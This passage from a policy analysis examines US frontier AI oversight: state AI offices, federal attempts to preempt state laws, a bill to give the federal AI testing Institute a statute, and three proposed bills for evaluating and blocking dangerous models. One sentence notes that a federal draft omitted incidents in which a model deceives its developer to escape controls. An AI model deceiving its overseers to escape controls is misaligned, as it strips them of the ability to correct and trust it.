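Like the Division, New York's office will mainly oversee what developers disclose. It should be somewhat better able to survive political change, because it belongs to an established regulator with its own lawyers and examiners. The regulator already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them, and it could fund an AI office the same way, so that the office would not have to compete for general tax money. But the governor nominates the regulator's head. The office will also face the same hiring problem as the Division, because bank examiners do not know how to judge a test of a model's hacking ability.

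### Federal attempts to override state laws

Unlike the Institute, a state office also faces the danger of *preemption*, in which Congress passes a federal law that overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate commerce committee rewrote the ban so that only states that complied could get certain federal broadband funds, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explained. The full Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the ban from the bill.

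Trump then tried to use executive power, ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law, but a state may hesitate to enforce one if it expects a lawsuit or the loss of federal money. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has "actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

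Congress returned to the subject in June 2026 with the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thought the draft's wording could override three existing state laws on frontier developers.

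Some conservatives and people who wanted more AI regulation disliked the draft's federal preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that, as written, its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

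The federal rules would have been broader than the state laws in one respect. The draft did not require actual harm before an event counted as a critical safety incident, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, so it could have covered near misses that the state laws exclude. But unlike those laws, it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls.

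In July the two representatives replaced the draft with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on third-party audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Those three subjects cover most of the Division's work. If Congress had also overridden older state laws on them, the Division could have remained in law with almost no work to do.

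A state testing laboratory would probably have been safer from federal preemption. When a public university tests an open-weight model, it imposes no duty on the developer, so Congress has no state rule to override. Preemption mainly threatens a state's power to impose requirements on companies, including requirements to give access to unreleased models.

The threat to state laws has eased for now. None of the three main frontier AI bills in Congress in early December 2026 would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said it would leave room for Utah and other states to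 set their own safeguards.

### A statute for the federal tester

Obernolte has been trying to establish the Institute in law since 2024. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for his latest bill, which would also rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

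Obernolte himself called the amount "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the Institute needed. He also proposed removing a limit on how many "critical technical experts" it could hire, but withdrew that too. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, agreed that the budget should be higher and promised to settle the figure later. But none of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

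A statute would stop a president from closing the Institute by order, but it would not necessarily make the Institute independent. The Great American AI Act contained similar provisions and, according to DLA Piper, left the choice of director to the Secretary of Commerce. The White House could have forced out Burns just as quickly under that arrangement. Congress could protect the Institute more by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the Institute to publish its findings, with exceptions for secrets. The publication rule would probably matter more because it would still apply while the director's post was empty.

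The three December proposals go well beyond establishing the Institute in law. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table draws on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer |
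| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Control over releases | Government can block dangerous models | Developer needs approval before release | Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Republican sponsor | None | None | Maloy |

The July version of FRONTIER defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). SB 1047 used the same figure, so a federal regulator using this definition would have had the same problem as California with efficiently trained models.

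MONITOR would create a full licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues see as a formal version of what the White House already does when it decides whether a model can be released. A law would at least give developers a known procedure. Third Way, a think tank that wants compulsory vetting, considers the Institute an obvious choice to decide whether a model is safe to release, but also sees private verification organisations as a strong option.

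SAFE is the only one of the three that relies on government staff for testing. Its evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. They could therefore see a model much earlier than the Institute did under its 2024 agreements and ask the engineers why a test had failed.

Evaluators who spend years at one company can come to see things its way or hope for a job there. This is a known drawback of stationing examiners at the largest banks, as American bank supervisors already do. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though each would have to learn a new company's systems.

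It would also take a lot of people. Four evaluators at each of five developers would be 20 people, at least half of the 20 to 40 employees the Institute's present budget might support. The rest would still have to build new tests, assess Chinese models and write guidance. Even Obernolte's $20 million might not cover all of this.

SAFE would also let the Secretary of Commerce, who invited the White House to help run the Institute according to The Information's source, stop a company from releasing a model. This power would take effect almost immediately in an emergency, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the evaluators might not reach the companies until the middle of 2028. Until then, the Secretary would have to decide whether to stop a release based on whatever evidence the Institute's present staff and the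 developers could provide.
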